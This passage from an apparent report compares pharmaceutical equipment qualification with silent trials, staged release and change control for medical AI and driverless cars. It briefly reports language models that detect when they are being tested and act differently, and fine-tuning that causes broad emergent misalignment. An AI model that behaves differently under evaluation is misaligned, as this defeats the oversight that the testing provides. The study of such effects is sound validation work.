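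A silent run in New York tested EAGLE, a model that predicts from a microscope slide whether a lung tumour has an *EGFR* mutation, which affects the choice of drug. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center normally gives patients a rapid genetic test, which uses up scarce tissue, and then full sequencing, which takes two to three weeks. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) wanted to skip the rapid test whenever EAGLE's score was very high or very low.

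The researchers prepared EAGLE's silent trial much as a plant would prepare PQ. On past slides, EAGLE had an AUROC of 0.90 for samples from the original tumour but only 0.75 for samples from places where the cancer had spread, so they limited the trial to original tumours. They chose the thresholds on an earlier group of patients, then ran the model on new cases as they arrived and checked its results against sequencing. The AUROC in the trial was 0.890. They calculated that the hospital could avoid up to 43 percent of rapid tests and still screen as well as before.

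EAGLE did not perform equally well for all patients elsewhere. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, ran it on past slides from 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, including samples from places where the cancer had spread. AUROC was 0.83 overall, but 0.68 in Asian patients and 0.66 in samples from the lining of the lungs. The figure for Asian patients is uncertain because there were only about 95 of them (95 percent interval 0.55 to 0.78), but a group that small also has little effect on the overall AUROC.

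Rakaee and colleagues also tried skipping the rapid test for very high and very low scores. This avoided up to 57 percent of the tests, and the combined method found 84 percent of the mutations. At Sloan Kettering, the rapid test alone had found 92 percent. The patients and thresholds differed, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, a hospital that wants to use EAGLE should do its own silent run and check that the run includes enough patients from each group the hospital treats.

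Silent runs also show how often the system produces an answer. Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible, the system processes 900 of them in time, and 890 of the results are correct. The supplier could report 99 percent accuracy, but the hospital received a correct result in time for only 89 percent of eligible patients. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe tracking software that they have used for silent runs of EAGLE at three institutions. It records each slide it finds, each failed job and each result. It also gives every combination of slide and model version its own key, so that it does not process the same slide again when its searches overlap, and it logs deliberate retries separately. A plant could use a similar log to meet the draft's requirement to record each use of test data. The paper shows that the software works in different hospitals, but gives no new figures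 for EAGLE's accuracy.

Reporting results by month can reveal changes that an average would hide. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, in which a model predicted on admission how long each child would stay. The team calculated results for each month of the run, which covered 1,052 admissions in the first six months of 2024. This period included winter and early summer but not a full year.

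The right answer is harder to establish for the vial inspector than for EAGLE, because the plant has no equivalent of gene sequencing. Experts could re-examine every vial on which the model and the inspectors disagree, but this would not reveal the defects that both missed. If each misses 10 percent and the misses are independent, both will miss about 3 of 300 defects. But the same vials may be hard for both, in which case both could miss as many as 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe this effect in programs written by separate teams for the same job. The programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using two of them helped less than it would have if their failures had been independent. The plant should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the vials that both accepted. The sample would have to be large, since perhaps only one in several thousand of these vials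 would be defective.

Hospitals have no agreed way to conduct silent runs. Campanella, Croken and colleagues cite a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. The review's preprint, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, notes that no formal guidelines exist, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that teams vary hugely in how they run silent trials and what they measure. A supplier's statement that its product passed a silent run is therefore weak evidence on its own. The buyer should ask how many cases the run included, how long it lasted, who decided what the right answers were, and whether anyone changed the model during the run.

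### Testing the person and the model together

A steriliser kills the same number of spores whether or not its operators trust it, but the triage summariser can affect patients only through the nurse who reads the summary. A silent run cannot test that effect because the nurse does not see the summary. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a November 2026 review, concludes that silent runs can measure accuracy, technical reliability and delays, but cannot directly show whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

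How nurses respond to the summariser can decide whether it helps or harms, and a silent run does not measure this. Suppose nurses who read the full record overlook a blood thinner for 1 percent of the patients who take one, and a silent run shows that the summariser omits it for 2 percent. If nurses given the summary still check the record and catch four out of five omissions, they will overlook the drug for only 0.4 percent of patients. If they come to trust the summary and catch three out of ten, they will overlook it for 1.4 percent, which is worse than having no summariser.

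To measure the combined result, the hospital has to compare nurses who see the summaries with nurses who don't. The comparison would need about 11,600 patients on blood thinners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.4 percent. A small trial could detect a large effect on speed or a large increase in errors, but it would probably miss a rise of this size.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, used a comparison of this kind in 2025 for a language model that warned clinicians about possible mistakes. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), one group of clinicians saw the warnings, while for the others the system stored them without showing them. Penda could then compare visits where a warning appeared with visits where one would have appeared, instead of all visits, most of which may have needed no warning.

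Live use at Penda also revealed a problem that earlier testing had missed. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that many had slow computer systems, so the advice did not arrive in near-real time. A silent run can measure such delays if someone thinks to record them, but only live use can show whether clinicians with a patient waiting will tolerate a thirty-second delay or stop using the tool.

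For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review from September 2026, puts two stages between the silent run and routine use. In the first, researchers would study how clinicians respond to the model, including when they override it and when they accept its advice too readily. In the second, they would compare the model with normal care in a randomised trial. Few hospitals could run a randomised trial for every tool they buy, so many would probably go straight from the silent run to a phased rollout.

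Planting errors, such as the missing allergies suggested for OQ, is an easier way to test the reviewers. PQ would do this under normal working conditions, most importantly with errors as rare as they usually are. Nurses will look for mistakes in a training session where every third summary is faulty, but they may not on an ordinary shift where perhaps one in fifty is. To avoid planting errors in the care of real patients, the hospital could mix a few invented patients into a realistic simulated shift with the usual interruptions.

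Some recent language models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which is a separate problem with using invented patients. If a model behaves differently in a test, the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in normal use. A silent run on live records should be harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary work, which is another reason to do one before relying on simulated cases.

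If a firm relies on human review to justify testing a model less, clause 3.3 of the draft Annex 22 requires the firm to describe the operator's responsibility in the intended use and to monitor the operator's work like any other manual process. Under clause 10.5, the firm keeps records of the reviews, and for a critical process the operator may have to check every output. In Pharmaceutical Online, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari describes this as trading some model testing for monitoring of the operator. He says the monitoring is harder because most teams have much more practice at testing software.

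The draft does not specify how much less testing a given amount of review can justify. The sample-size formula suggests that the saving may be small. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer catches 95 percent of errors, the firm needs 59 planted errors with no misses. To show this for each of thirty reviewers, it needs 1,770. The firm could plant far fewer errors if it pooled the results, but a few careless reviewers might then go unnoticed.

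A person who sees one output at a time also cannot detect some errors, as with the tool that underrated deviations at the packaging site. A firm that relies on human review should therefore still test the model on each subgroup and have someone compare approved outputs across sites, products and shifts.

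## Staged release of AI in hospitals and on roads compared with the four stages

After a silent run, a hospital still has to decide how many nurses should get the triage summariser on the first day. It could give the summaries to three nurses for a month before giving them to thirty. Recent guidance for radiology departments suggests a similar gradual release, and California requires makers of driverless cars to test in stages before they open a service. These schemes follow nearly the same order as the four stages of equipment qualification, but the system starts to affect patients or other road users before the evidence is complete.

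### Radiology departments

In May 2026 the American College of Radiology, the main US organisation for radiologists, approved its first practice parameter, or formal guidance, on AI for medical images. It wrote the parameter with SIIM, a society for imaging informatics. The College's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists the main steps for a site, which are to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of its AI tools, test each tool locally before deployment, monitor it against defined stop rules, and protect patients' privacy.

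The governance group acts as the gate. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the version sent to the college's council for approval, describes a group that includes at least one imaging physician and oversees the selection, testing, deployment and withdrawal of each tool. Its minutes record the decisions and any risks it accepts. Neither the doctor who requests a tool nor its supplier should take part in the decision on it. This is stricter than the gate for the steriliser, because there the operations manager signs the results for a machine that their own department needs.

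The inventory covers part of installation qualification (IQ). It records each tool's version, deployment date, intended use and the rules for which images it receives. But the text does not mention a replay check against the supplier's results, so a department could record the right version and still miss a change in image format.

Local acceptance testing combines operational qualification (OQ) with performance qualification (PQ). The department agrees on measures of acceptable performance in advance, then tests the tool on its own images, which should come from several makes of scanner and include poor-quality and low-dose ones. It can test the tool in an environment cut off from patient care, or after giving it to a few doctors, though the college's published summary mentions only testing before deployment. If doctors get the tool first, some patients' scans go through it before it has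 passed. The main safeguard is that the parameter limits use to doctors who could read the same scan without AI.

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework from a radiology journal, includes a limited trial as a formal step. A department first tests the model on its own past data, then runs the limited trial, moves to full deployment, and monitors for drift and changes in clinical performance. Throughout, it also assesses whether the tool is worth having, financially and otherwise. Equipment qualification does not include this assessment. Its tests check only the buyer's written requirements, so a plant can qualify a steriliser that was a poor purchase.

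Neither document is binding. The American College of Radiology calls its parameter an educational tool and says it should not be used to set a legal standard of care. A doctor who departs from it substantially may consider noting the reasons in the patient's record. The parameter could still matter in court, because an Arizona appeals court in 2003 described such published standards as useful in determining what a doctor owes a patient. Accreditation might eventually give the steps more force, but the college is still developing the process, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026).

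Norwegian health services have a binding duty to be professionally sound. The country's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, concludes from this that hospitals should test AI on their own data, even if the AI has the CE mark that products need for sale in Europe. A hospital can test less if another institution with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable procedures has already validated the system, and should test more if the system will act with a high degree of autonomy. This is close to the rule that lets a plant skip repeating a factory test if transport and installation cannot affect the result. It is hard to know when patients are similar enough, as the uneven results for the lung-cancer model EAGLE showed.

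### Commissioning in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments have long had their own version of the four stages. When a hospital buys a linear accelerator, the machine that produces the treatment beam, its physicists first run acceptance tests to confirm that the machine meets the purchase specification. They then commission it by measuring the beam at many depths and field sizes, entering the measurements into the treatment planning software, and checking that the planned dose matches the measured dose. The hospital treats its first patient only after commissioning, and the measurements become the baseline for routine checks.

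Mahmood and colleagues, many of them medical physicists or imaging researchers, want a similar sequence for medical AI, modelled on the way hospitals install imaging equipment. Staff review the supplier's information before purchase, then install the tool and run the supplier's reference data through it. They next test it on past local cases, including rare ones and images with known faults, and finally on live cases, generally before the tool can influence a clinical decision. The results become the baseline for later monitoring. This is the hospital scheme closest to equipment qualification, because it checks installation separately from performance and normally finishes testing before clinical use.

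A common use of AI in radiotherapy is to outline organs on a scan so that the planning software can steer the dose away from them. To commission such a tool, a department could run it on past scans that its doctors had already outlined. Average agreement would be a poor pass mark, because an outline can match the doctors' almost everywhere and still leave out the few millimetres of spinal cord nearest the tumour, where the dose changes most steeply. The physicists should therefore also recalculate the dose with the AI's outlines and compare it with the dose from the doctors' outlines.

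Language models are harder to commission than radiotherapy machines because they have no beam to measure. In *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology*, Khanmohammadi, Ghassemi and colleagues (2025) propose assessing a model's purpose and clinical fit, technical performance, bias, legal and ethical implications, and quality assurance before clinical use. They also recommend version control and testing in an isolated environment. Their review suggests at least one worst case to test, which is negated symptoms. Software that extracts side effects from clinical notes has done worse on these, so it might list nausea for a patient whose note reads "no nausea".

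They call their framework preliminary, and the sequence that Mahmood and colleagues propose is also only a recommendation. The rules for some hospital machines are much firmer. Mahmood and colleagues suggest, as a model for AI, the US law on mammography. It requires facilities to carry out acceptance tests and routine checks, and to compare their findings with biopsy results every year.

### California's permits for driverless cars

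California's scheme is binding. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, under which a company that wants to run driverless cars needs three permits in a fixed order:

1. **Testing with a driver.** An employee or contractor sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over.
2. **Driverless testing.** According to California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must first drive at least 50,000 miles autonomously with a test driver in the car. Members of the public may ride in test cars if nobody pays.
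3. **Deployment.** California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles, this time under the driverless testing permit.

These distances apply to ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles at each step, and robotaxi companies also need to satisfy the state's utilities commission.

The company has to define an operational design domain, which means the roads, weather, hours and other conditions the system is designed for. This is similar to the intended use in design qualification (DQ), but the company must also certify that the car cannot drive itself outside those conditions. A hospital that had tested its record summariser only on adults could likewise configure the software not to summarise a child's record.

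The company also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV reviews it, may consult outside experts, and can refuse to let the company proceed, a power that equipment qualification gives to no outside body.

The pass mark is much less definite than those for the steriliser. The rules fix how far the cars must drive but not how many failures are acceptable. The company reports collisions, hard braking and breakdowns, and the DMV decides whether it is satisfied. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The DMV can therefore consider how serious each incident was, but a company cannot know in advance what result will fail.

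The mileage alone is weak evidence. Under the sample-size formula used for PQ, driving 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that failures occur less than about once every 17,000 miles, with 95 percent confidence. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars kill fewer people. Rare conditions receive even less testing. If a car passes one active roadworks closure per thousand miles, it will pass 50 in 50,000 miles. Handling all 50 correctly would show only that the car is at least 94 percent reliable at such closures.

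The steps of the four schemes match the stages roughly as follows:

| Stage | American College of Radiology | *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* | Mahmood and colleagues | California DMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | Selection by set criteria | No separate step | Review of supplier's information | Operating conditions, safety case |
| IQ | Inventory (partial match) | No separate step | Installation, run on reference data | No separate step |
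| OQ | Local acceptance testing | Tests on past local data | Tests on past local cases | Tests described in safety case, miles with a driver |
| PQ | Acceptance testing with a few users (optional) | Limited deployment | Live cases before clinical use | Driverless test miles |
| Monitoring and requalification | Monitoring, stop rules | Surveillance | Routine checks, revalidation | Incident reports, amended permits |
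| No counterpart in equipment qualification | Comparison with other sites through a registry | Value assessment | Ethical review | Public notice before driverless service |

The loosest match is between OQ and California's testing with a driver. This testing takes place in ordinary traffic, so it resembles PQ more than a deliberate test of worst cases. California also has no counterpart of a silent run. Only miles that the car drives itself count, so other road users are exposed from the first mile, though a person is ready to brake. A silent run could not completely replace these miles, because other drivers respond to what the car does.

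IQ has the weakest counterpart overall. In California, a company needs an amended permit before it makes any of seven changes listed by the state's DMV, such as adding a type of road, a geographic area or a model of car. For an ordinary car, the amendment requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. The list includes a change in operating hours but not a new version of the driving software, although the new version may matter more for an AI system.

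### Losing approval for one type of road

The DMV can also withdraw part of an approval, as it did with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2026. Potter recounts the events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over a recall concerning construction zones. In June it reported more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, and it resumed the service later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

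Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated". It also says that its driverless cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The restriction could be justified even if that figure is right, because an average over all roads is weak evidence about closed freeway lanes, just as a good overall detection rate for the vial inspector can hide missed cracks. The California DMV also did not have to wait for an injury, because it defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete.

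*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless service continues on city streets. In effect, it has returned to the first permit for freeways while keeping the third for other roads. Similarly, if spores survived only in the steriliser's largest load, a plant could withdraw approval for that load and continue sterilising smaller ones.

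To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing that it has corrected the problem. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That could require a lot of evidence. Suppose Waymo's cars used to enter one in every 2,000 closures they encountered. After a correction, they would have to encounter about 6,000 closures without entering any to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen. At one closure per thousand miles, that means six million miles of driving. Testing with mock closures on a track would be much faster, but like artificial cracks in vials, mock closures may be easier to recognise than real ones.

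Waymo returned to freeways after the earlier recall, and its cars entered closed lanes again. The DMV said that previous corrective measures had not solved the problem. A few weeks of driving without incident would be weak evidence that the cars are ready to return a second time.

### Finishing the checks before use or during it

A plant normally finishes qualifying a machine before using it for routine production. With staged release, an organisation lets a small number of people depend on an AI system, studies what happens, and then adds more people, so each step supplies part of the evidence for the next.

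Drug makers have a close equivalent in concurrent validation, where a firm sells a product while still validating the process that makes it. The European Commission's Annex 15 allows this only in exceptional circumstances, where there is a strong benefit-risk ratio for patients. A shortage of an essential medicine might qualify. The firm must justify the decision in writing and have authorised staff approve it. It also needs enough data to show that every batch is uniform and meets its acceptance criteria, and the person who certifies the batch must have the results before doing so.

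Staged release of AI often lacks that protection. Nobody can inspect a driverless trip before it takes place. A test driver comes closest by supervising every second of every trip, but California gives up that check when it issues the second permit. A hospital could keep a similar check for longer by having a second nurse compare each summary with the full record before the first nurse acts on it. This would cancel any time saved, so it would be practical only while the summariser served a few patients.

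A drug maker treats concurrent validation as an exception because it can usually get the same evidence beforehand, by making batches and not selling them. A hospital cannot find out beforehand how nurses will behave after months of mostly correct summaries, so some learning from real patients is unavoidable. The hospital could still write a justification, as drug makers do, listing what it can learn only from live use and why. Missing pages and known omissions would not belong on that list, because earlier checks can find them.

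How much a staged release reveals depends on the size of the groups and on whether anyone notices failures. Suppose the summariser makes a dangerous omission for one patient in a thousand. If the hospital launches it for 10,000 patients at once, it should expect about ten omissions. If it starts with 100 patients and then adds 1,000 more, it should expect about one before the wider launch, with a two in three chance of at least one. But if staff notice only one omission in five, the chance that they learn of the problem in time falls to about 20 percent.

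A driverless car's mistakes are easier to notice than those of an AI that summarizes patient records. Other people can see a car in a closed lane, and someone filmed the Waymo car on Interstate 280. If a summary omits a blood thinner, staff may never notice, or may think the nurse made the mistake. A hospital that releases AI in stages therefore needs to look for failures, for example by having a pharmacist compare a random sample of summaries with the records.

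Assess-AI, a new registry described by the American College of Radiology, compares an AI tool's output with findings that a language model extracts from the radiologist's report. If the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report and accepted a mistake, the report and the AI's output will agree, and the registry will count the case as a success. Departments could reduce this problem by having a second radiologist read some scans without the AI.

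### Whether the order of checks matters

The four stages run in a fixed order partly so that staff can trace failures. Suppose a nurse overlooks a blood thinner in the first week of live use. The software may have cut off the page that listed the drug, the model may have left it out of the summary, or the nurse may have missed it there. If the hospital has already confirmed that complete records reach the model and measured how often the model omits drugs, it can concentrate on the nurse and the screen. Without those checks, it has to investigate all three possibilities at once while the department is still treating patients. The Toronto team's long search for a file-format error shows how much time this can take.

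The order also puts few people at risk while faults are most likely. A wrong model file would affect every patient, but a replay check can find it without harming anyone.

But the order puts the most important evidence last. If the hospital spends a month on documents and installation, two months on OQ and three on a silent run, it first learns in the seventh month whether nurses make better decisions. By then the supplier may have announced that it will withdraw the model. The hospital must also set the timetable without knowing whether the summariser would prevent serious errors or cause them. If it would prevent two a month, six months of checks would let twelve happen, but if it would cause two a month, the checks would prevent twelve.

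The limited deployments in the radiology schemes produce some of this evidence earlier, but they put the first patients at some risk. A safer option is to run tests out of order only when they cannot affect anyone's care. For example, the hospital could move the simulated shift from PQ to the second month and use an unfinished version of the summariser. This would not measure rare harms, but it could show that nurses ignore the summary or cannot find the link to the record. The hospital could then change the design before spending months on tests.

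These arguments rest mostly on reasoning and individual cases. None of the thirteen references in the American College of Radiology's text appears to compare outcomes at practices with and without staged checks. Comparing existing hospitals would be misleading, because those that test carefully probably also have more staff and better records. A large hospital group could instead randomly assign its sites to follow the full sequence or to start with a closely supervised limited release. It would need to measure the number of serious errors, the time taken to find each fault, and the months that patients waited for a tool that turned out to help. Serious errors are rare, so the group would probably need many sites to detect a difference in them, but it would need far fewer to compare the time taken to find faults.

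## Changes made by users and the checks they undo

The results of the four stages, or of a staged release, apply only to the system that staff tested. A supplier can make them out of date by replacing the model. The buyer's own staff can also make them out of date, often without realising it.

This is a smaller problem with a steriliser. Moving a steam inlet takes tools, parts and an engineer, and the plant has to approve the work. PIC/S expects firms to assess every modification under change control. Replacing a part can count as planned maintenance, but only if the quality unit agrees that the new part is equivalent. Operators can adjust some settings themselves, but the plant can lock the controls to the range in which OQ showed that the machine works.

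People still find ways around such limits. In the Devonport case, the operators changed how they ran the autoclave and passed the changes on by word of mouth. But they had to be at the machine to do it, and they could affect only the loads they ran. A nurse manager who can edit the triage summariser's prompt can change every summary in the department by typing one sentence. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new prompts or reference documents can alter a regulated product's behaviour without any visible change to its code.

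### Eight changes and the stages they affect

Many of these changes make an entry in the IQ inventory out of date. Staff can correct an entry in a minute, but repeating checks takes much longer. Each stage builds on the one before, so a change that undoes one stage also puts the later ones in doubt. The table gives the earliest stage whose checks no longer hold.

| Change | Earliest stage undone | Why | Would anyone notice? |
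|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | OQ | Nobody has tested the model with the new instructions | Only if the software logs edits, since the output may still read well |
| New documents in the store | IQ | The search index may now contain outdated or conflicting files | The person who added them, but probably not the people reading the output |
| New tool or data connection | DQ | The design review did not cover the new data or permissions | IT staff, if they have to grant access |
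| Moved decision threshold | OQ | The measured error rates apply to the old threshold | Staff see more or fewer ejected vials, but not the missed defects |
| Fine-tuning | DQ | The supplier's documents describe a different model | Staff know about the training, but often not about its side effects |
| New site or patient group | DQ | The inputs differ from those in the intended use | Probably not, because the software is the same |
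| New task | DQ | The pass marks are for a different task | Only if someone reads the logs |
| Greater reliance on the output | PQ | The people in the trial checked more carefully | Rarely, because it happens gradually |

### Edited prompts

Suppose a doctor finds the summaries too cautious and has someone add a line telling the model to be definite. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested similar instructions on Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 300 clinical questions, many of them missing important details, under two prompts. One prompt only asked for an accurate and safe answer. The other told the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, judge whether it had enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if it didn't.

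Another language model then marked the answers, counting an answer as unsafe if, for example, it gave a firm diagnosis or plan without enough information. The cautious prompt cut the share of unsafe answers from 49.3 to 24.7 percent.

The cautious prompt also made the models lay out their answers under four headings, which might have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, Afrasyab took 120 of the questions and tried the same headings with different instructions. Each row is based on 480 answers:

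| Prompt | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 46.7% |
| Headings, with no instruction to hold back or commit | 37.7% |
| Headings, with an instruction to hold back if information is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Headings, with an instruction to commit to a definite answer | 79.8% |

The doctor's extra line resembles the last row. It would probably also make the summaries more pleasant to read, so complaints would stop even though the risk had increased.

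The cautious prompt also lowered the share of correct diagnoses on cases with enough information for a diagnosis, from 80.3 to 50.3 percent. The drop was close to zero for GPT-5.5 but 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked well elsewhere will work with its own model.

The finding that the cautious prompt helped is more reliable than the estimate of how much it helped, which depends on the marker. The improvement was 24.7 points when the first language model marked the answers, but 13.1 points when a second one did. In a sample reviewed by three doctors, the first model had flagged every answer the doctors considered unsafe, but also 45 percent of those they considered safe.

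Edits that look helpful can make smaller models perform worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to prompts for two small models that an ordinary organisation could run on its own computers. One test checked whether answers contained and cited the right material from supplied documents. With the rules added to the user's prompt, one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, passed 9 of 30 cases instead of 26. However, stricter instructions about the output format made both models better at extracting data. Someone who edited a shared prompt to improve one function could easily damage another that they did not test.

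Adding examples to a prompt can also make a model less accurate. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 medical exam questions. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut its accuracy from 47.6 to 35.7 percent. The model also favoured certain answer letters more strongly, which suggests that it copied a pattern from the examples instead of learning from their content.

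Stronger models can be much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models scored 97 to 99 percent on questions from the US law school admission test, whether they received no prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. On a set of 1,037 questions, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were equivalent across prompts to within two points.

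The two sets of results are compatible. The law questions contain everything needed to answer them, and none of the prompts used with them changed what counted as a good answer. Afrasyab's prompts told the models to behave differently, and the models did. A stronger model may be less sensitive to careless wording, but it will probably follow a bad instruction more closely.

The repeatability tests from OQ do little to show how rewording a prompt changes a model's output. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that chose 20 genes from identical data under two similarly worded prompts. For some models, the two lists had very little in common, even when each prompt gave almost the same list every time. A hospital that ran its new prompt ten times and got ten matching summaries would not learn how they differed from the summaries its old prompt produced.

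Small edits also accumulate. If five people each add a line over a year, the last line may contradict the first, or refer to a document someone has since deleted. PIC/S warns that a series of minor changes to equipment may amount to a major one. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) recommends treating system prompts much as engineers treat configuration files, with version numbers, tests after each edit, and automatic checks for contradictions and stale references. It bases this recommendation on a collection of prompts, many of them leaked, that consisted mostly of operating instructions for tools, formats and files.

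### New documents, connections and thresholds

New documents can change a model's output even if nobody edits the prompt. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, each time with different supporting material. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could lead to serious harm. When the models received a good explanation written by a clinician, they chose one of these high-risk answers 2.6 percent of the time. Adding one distracting sentence to the explanation raised this to 3.5 percent, about a third more. Accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 92.5 percent, so a hospital that monitored accuracy alone might have dismissed the change.

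The way a system looks things up matters too. Wind and colleagues compared a single search of a radiology reference site with a multi-step search that also produced a report on what it found:

| Supporting material | Correct | High-risk errors | High-risk errors repeated consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

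The last column counts dangerous mistakes that a model made consistently when asked the same question many times. A hospital that upgraded from the single search to the multi-step one would get better accuracy but lose all of the single search's reduction in these mistakes. Asking the question again would not help a nurse spot them.

The supporting material explained 45 percent of the variation in high-risk errors between set-ups, compared with 8 percent for the model family. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because two of the six set-ups included text supporting the correct answer. Still, a hospital that carefully tests its choice of model but lets anyone add documents has probably put its effort in the wrong place.

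An approved, up-to-date document can also be the wrong one for the case. In Med Device Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, Kayla Britt imagines an AI agent reviewing a production record for a medicine. The agent compares a result with the limit in an approved specification for a different strength of the same product. The result is within that limit, so the agent does not flag it, and quality staff approve the record. A plant could create this fault by adding the second specification to a store that had held only one, and a list of the files would look correct. Britt recommends saving the specification that the system retrieved on each run, which would let an investigator find the mistake.

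Extra documents may also push other text past the model's input limit. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma 4B on questions about research abstracts. It answered 45.8 percent correctly with the full abstract and 34.5 percent with no abstract. With one half of the abstract it scored 44.5 percent, and with the other it scored 13.8 percent, much worse than with no abstract. The paper is inconsistent about which half produced which score.

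Connecting the summariser to the pharmacy database changes its design. Staff have to ask what the new data contain, what happens if the lookup fails, and whether the system can change prescriptions or only read them. IT staff would normally notice a new connection because they have to grant access, but some products may let users switch one on from a menu.

A model may not use a connected program even when the connection works. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested six models on tasks that a connected program could solve. In some tests, models that called the program were almost always right, but the wording of the prompt affected how often several of them called it. The hospital's pharmacy lookup could therefore pass its test in March and lose much of its benefit in April if a prompt edit makes the model call it less often.

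**Thresholds.** In the OQ example, the vial inspector sends vials that score between 0.2 and 0.6 to a human inspector. If a supervisor who is short of inspectors raises the lower limit to 0.6, the line accepts all of these vials. It then catches 80 of every 100 cracked vials instead of 93 or 94. The supervisor sees that the line is faster and needs less manual work, but not that it ships more cracked vials.

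A moved threshold takes the least work to check of all these changes. If the plant saved every score from OQ, the quality unit can calculate the results for the same vials under the new limits without photographing them again. But if the supervisor tries many limits and picks the one that looks best on those vials, the result will be too optimistic, and the plant will need to confirm it on new vials.

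### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Of the changes in the table, it is the most like rebuilding a machine. It takes data, computing power and usually an engineer, so the hospital should at least know that it has happened. Its effects on the rest of the model's behaviour are much harder to see.

Training on one narrow task can make a model behave badly on others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines why models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. It proposes that a model may rely on the same internal features for safe behaviour in many areas, so training that suppresses them for one task also suppresses them for others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a similar idea. After a narrow fine-tuning, 27.7 percent of a model's answers showed broad misalignment,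 but none did when the researchers suppressed one small part of the model's internal activity throughout training.

The purpose of the training examples seems to matter as well as their content. The 2026 paper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Someone who reviewed only the code in the two training sets would have expected similar models.

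A hospital has no reason to train its summariser on insecure code, so these experiments may exaggerate its risk. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it covers training tasks that are not necessarily harmful. It compared fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, with the originals. The fine-tuned models were worse on average in many categories of risk, but both became safer in the copyright category. The paper concludes that a few benchmarks or a single overall score cannot capture these uneven changes.

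The training log is unlikely to show the damage that narrow fine-tuning does to a model's behavior outside the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that this damage varied from one test question to another. They tried different learning schedules for one such fine-tuning, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and produced a model that behaved better outside it.

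Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the summariser on 2,000 old summaries to match its house style. Staff would check the style, and perhaps the drug lists. They would be less likely to check how the model handles a note about self-harm, because the training did not involve self-harm. A plant that trains its vial inspector on pictures of a new stopper should likewise test it again on cracks and fibres.

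### New sites and patients

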